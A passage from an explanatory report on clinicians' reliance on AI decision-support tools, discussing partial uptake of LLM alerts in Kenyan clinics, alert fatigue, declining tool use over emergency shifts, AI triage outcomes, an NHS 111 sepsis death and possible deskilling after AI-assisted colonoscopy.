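Although 92% of the alerts were at least mostly sound, officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

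Only 82 alerts fell short of "mostly safe and appropriate", so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to sound advice. Officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from officers who followed some or all of it. The typical problem was apparently that an officer did only part of what a good alert recommended.

In most of the vignette experiments on wrong advice, by contrast, clinicians accepted too much of it. One reason for the difference is that those experiments planted many errors, while only 42 of these 1,000 alerts were unsafe, so the officers had far more chances to rely on the software too little than too much. The officers had also settled on a plan before the alert appeared. Changing an answer in an experiment takes one click, but an officer may have to question the patient again, order a test or withdraw a prescription.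 While designing the tool, Penda tried showing advice only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, and learned that the officer had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to go back on it.

The 71.6% figure may exaggerate how often officers were wrong. The panel worked from the records, so an officer who asked the extra question but didn't write down the answer could look negligent. The panel also had to know the LLM's advice to judge the response, which may have made the advice seem more obvious than it was during the consultation. Even so, training these officers only to be more suspicious of AI would probably make their care worse.

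### Alert fatigue

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* lists distrust, disrupted work and alert fatigue among the reasons hospital AI tools are poorly adopted. Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that were wrong or unimportant.

In the Michigan study of Epic's first sepsis model, most alerts were false, and even a correct alert is of little use if doctors are already treating the patient. Scores reached the alert level in 6,971 hospital stays, including those of 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to look into about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up, which would take more than three hours at five minutes an alert.

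The number of alerts can also rise suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined the same model in the weeks around the first COVID-19 cases. Alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day went from 9% to 21%. On a ward of 30 patients, that means going from about three alerts a day to six, at a time when staff were less able to check them.

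A nurse who has checked seven false alarms has learned that the alert is often wrong, so it is reasonable for her to respond less urgently to the eighth. But she can't tell beforehand which alert is real, and asking her to be more vigilant doesn't solve this. The hospital has to remove alerts that rarely change treatment, even though raising the threshold means missing some patients.

In early tests at Penda, the LLM gave red alerts whenever a clinical officer's notes on the patient's history were incomplete. Penda relaxed that standard because meeting it would have required too large a change in how officers worked, but missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. A design fault also meant that acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check and another alert before the officer had finished typing.

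Red alerts were still common. During the earlier study, the share of visits in which the LLM's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, which would be a fall from nine to seven a day for an officer who sees 20 patients. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning to avoid mistakes. Officers may also have learned which fields the software checks, which would improve the notes more than the care.

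Most of the alerts the Kenyan officers received were correct, so false alarms can't be the main reason they left so much advice unfinished. Clinicians can also tire of correct alerts if each one adds work for a patient who will probably recover anyway.

### Use over a shift

Clinicians can also stop opening a tool altogether. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a system built on several LLMs. Over four weeks, the researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the system. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units.

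Physicians' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each extra hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician would open it by 28% (confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a physician who uses the system for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue, but these figures don't establish that. Near the end of a shift, physicians may take on fewer new patients or be finishing cases for which they have already consulted the system. The decline over four weeks needs another explanation, because shifts presumably didn't get longer. Some physicians may have tried SHAKED out of curiosity and then decided that they rarely learned anything new from it. They still found it useful for some jobs, and the odds of use were about three times as high when a radiology consultation was involved.

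If tiredness makes physicians less likely to open a tool, they will use it less just when they are more likely to make mistakes. An average accuracy figure would not show this. Suppose a tool would correct 10 errors per 100 patients if physicians opened it for every patient, whatever the time of day. A department that assumes they open it for half of all patients would expect it to correct 5 errors per 100. If they open it for only 10% of patients in the last hours of a shift, it would correct 1 error per 100 during those hours.

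Penda's experience suggests that one remedy is to run the software automatically. The first version of AI Consult worked only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Staff sometimes ignored its advice even when it was right. Penda then made it run in the background. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied the button version in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, using usage records and data from 42 members of staff. According to Agweyu and colleagues, the officers saw it as an aid that made them more thorough and left decisions to them. With the automatic version, tired staff no longer have to remember to open the tool, but it also creates the conditions for alert fatigue.

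### AI triage in emergency departments

Three American emergency departments adopted a triage tool that also runs automatically and gives the nurse a short explanation of what raised or lowered the patient's risk. Taylor and colleagues evaluated it by comparing 180 days before and after its introduction at each site. Levin and colleagues, some of whom work for the diagnostics company Danaher, report the main operational results in a later economic analysis.

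| Urgency level the nurse assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (most urgent) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4–5 (least urgent) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

(The first row is what remains after subtracting the other two from the total.)

Nurses put patients whose urgency is unclear in level 3, and those patients often wait longest. After nurses began using the tool, they placed far more patients in the two least urgent levels. Patients in those levels often go to a fast track, where staff can treat them without a bed. The typical stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other changes, Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool.

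The nurses could override the software's recommendation, so these figures describe nurses and software together. They measure speed better than safety. The number of patients in the top two levels hardly changed while visits rose by 9%, which would be a good result if the extra patients had minor problems but a bad one if some were seriously ill. To find out, a hospital has to check how many of the patients who later died or needed intensive care had been placed in level 1 or 2, before and after the change. The study also had no comparison hospitals without the tool, and it covered much of the pandemic, when the mix of patients was changing.

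Disagreements between nurses and software are harder to interpret. Epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a separate study by Nover and colleagues (2025) in which triage nurses predicted whether each patient would be admitted. The nurses identified 65% of the patients who were admitted, compared with 71% for a machine-learning model, and were slightly less accurate overall. Combining their predictions with the model's was no better than using the model alone. Unlike the physicians who assessed patients with stomach bleeding, the nurses seem to have had little useful information that the model lacked. But a nurse who can see the patient may know more about whether they can safely wait an hour, which is a different question from whether they will eventually need a bed.

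Reports in October 2026 that AI triage raises false alarms trace back to Ashour, Sami and colleagues' 2026 review of 27 studies, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*. The review estimated that AI-assisted triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. The researchers calculated these numbers from assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the alert threshold would be set, rather than observing them in a hospital.

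If the assumptions are right, a department with 200 visits a day would have one or two extra false alarms daily and would catch one more critically ill patient every one to four days. In the worst case, there would be 10 false alarms for every extra patient caught. Most people would accept that for a life-threatening illness, provided the department had room to examine the extra patients promptly. Otherwise, the false alarms would delay care for others, a harm the calculation leaves out.

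There is little evidence on triage tools in primary care. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. No study reported a serious adverse event caused by a tool, but the studies were often small. In one, the tool under-triaged 14 of 126 assessments, and none of the 14 involved life-threatening symptoms. Finding no life-threatening cases under-triaged in 126 assessments is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3%, which would be alarming in a national service.

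Patients also don't always do what the software tells them. In another study in the review, 53% of the people a tool triaged as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or recovered, but a nurse shouldn't assume that a patient who received urgent advice has acted on it.

### A death after a call to NHS 111

Investigators' reports can show how a particular failure happened, which studies that report averages can miss. William Mead, a one-year-old from Cornwall, died of sepsis in December 2014 after a chest infection. His mother had rung NHS 111, where a call adviser without medical training worked through the computer's questions, and the call did not lead to emergency care. NHS England's investigation, published in January 2016, concluded that the computer system was not sensitive enough to the signs of sepsis, and that a doctor taking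 the call would probably have recognised William's cries as those of a child in distress.

The adviser could hear the crying, but the pathway gave it too little weight and the adviser wasn't trained to go beyond the questions. This is strong evidence that the pathway and adviser together can fail this way, and a good reason to add the case to the tests that any new version of the software must pass, as Ilicki and colleagues did with Swedish calls.

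We can't tell from this case how often such failures happen. NHS Pathways handles millions of calls, and one death could occur whether the service is safer or more dangerous than the alternatives. Investigators also rarely hear about calls in which the software helped get a child to hospital in time. The case doesn't prove that doctors should answer the phones, either. The investigators knew that William had died when they considered what a doctor would have noticed, and the Danish study described earlier found more under-triage by GPs than by nurses using software. The investigation also identified failings by the GPs involved in his care, so replacing the software wouldn't have removed every cause.

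### Skill after working with AI

A clinician who relies on good software for years may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres then did some examinations with AI and some without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

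| Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is 6 percentage points (confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a loss of this size within three months would be worrying. The researchers suggest that doctors who got used to the AI's prompts became less attentive without them.

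But the detection rate was also lower with AI than before the centres had it. Trials of these systems usually find that they raise detection, so something else may have changed at the same time. The patients may have had fewer adenomas, for example. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, and doctors who hurry find less. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything that differed between the two periods.

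A comparison group would help separate these explanations. If similar doctors at centres without AI had dropped from 28% to 25% over the same months, about half of the 6-point fall would have had nothing to do with AI. If their rate had stayed at 28%, loss of skill would be much more convincing. A longer study could also test whether the doctors recovered after some weeks without AI.

In Kenya, the falling share of red alerts suggests instead that officers were learning, but Penda measured it while the software was switched on. Officers who expect a warning may write better notes and still miss more when the system is down. Penda could test this by switching the alerts off for a random sample of sessions and having physicians review the patients' care. An emergency department could test its triage tool the same way in cases where a nurse reviews the decision before the patient is sent to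 wait.
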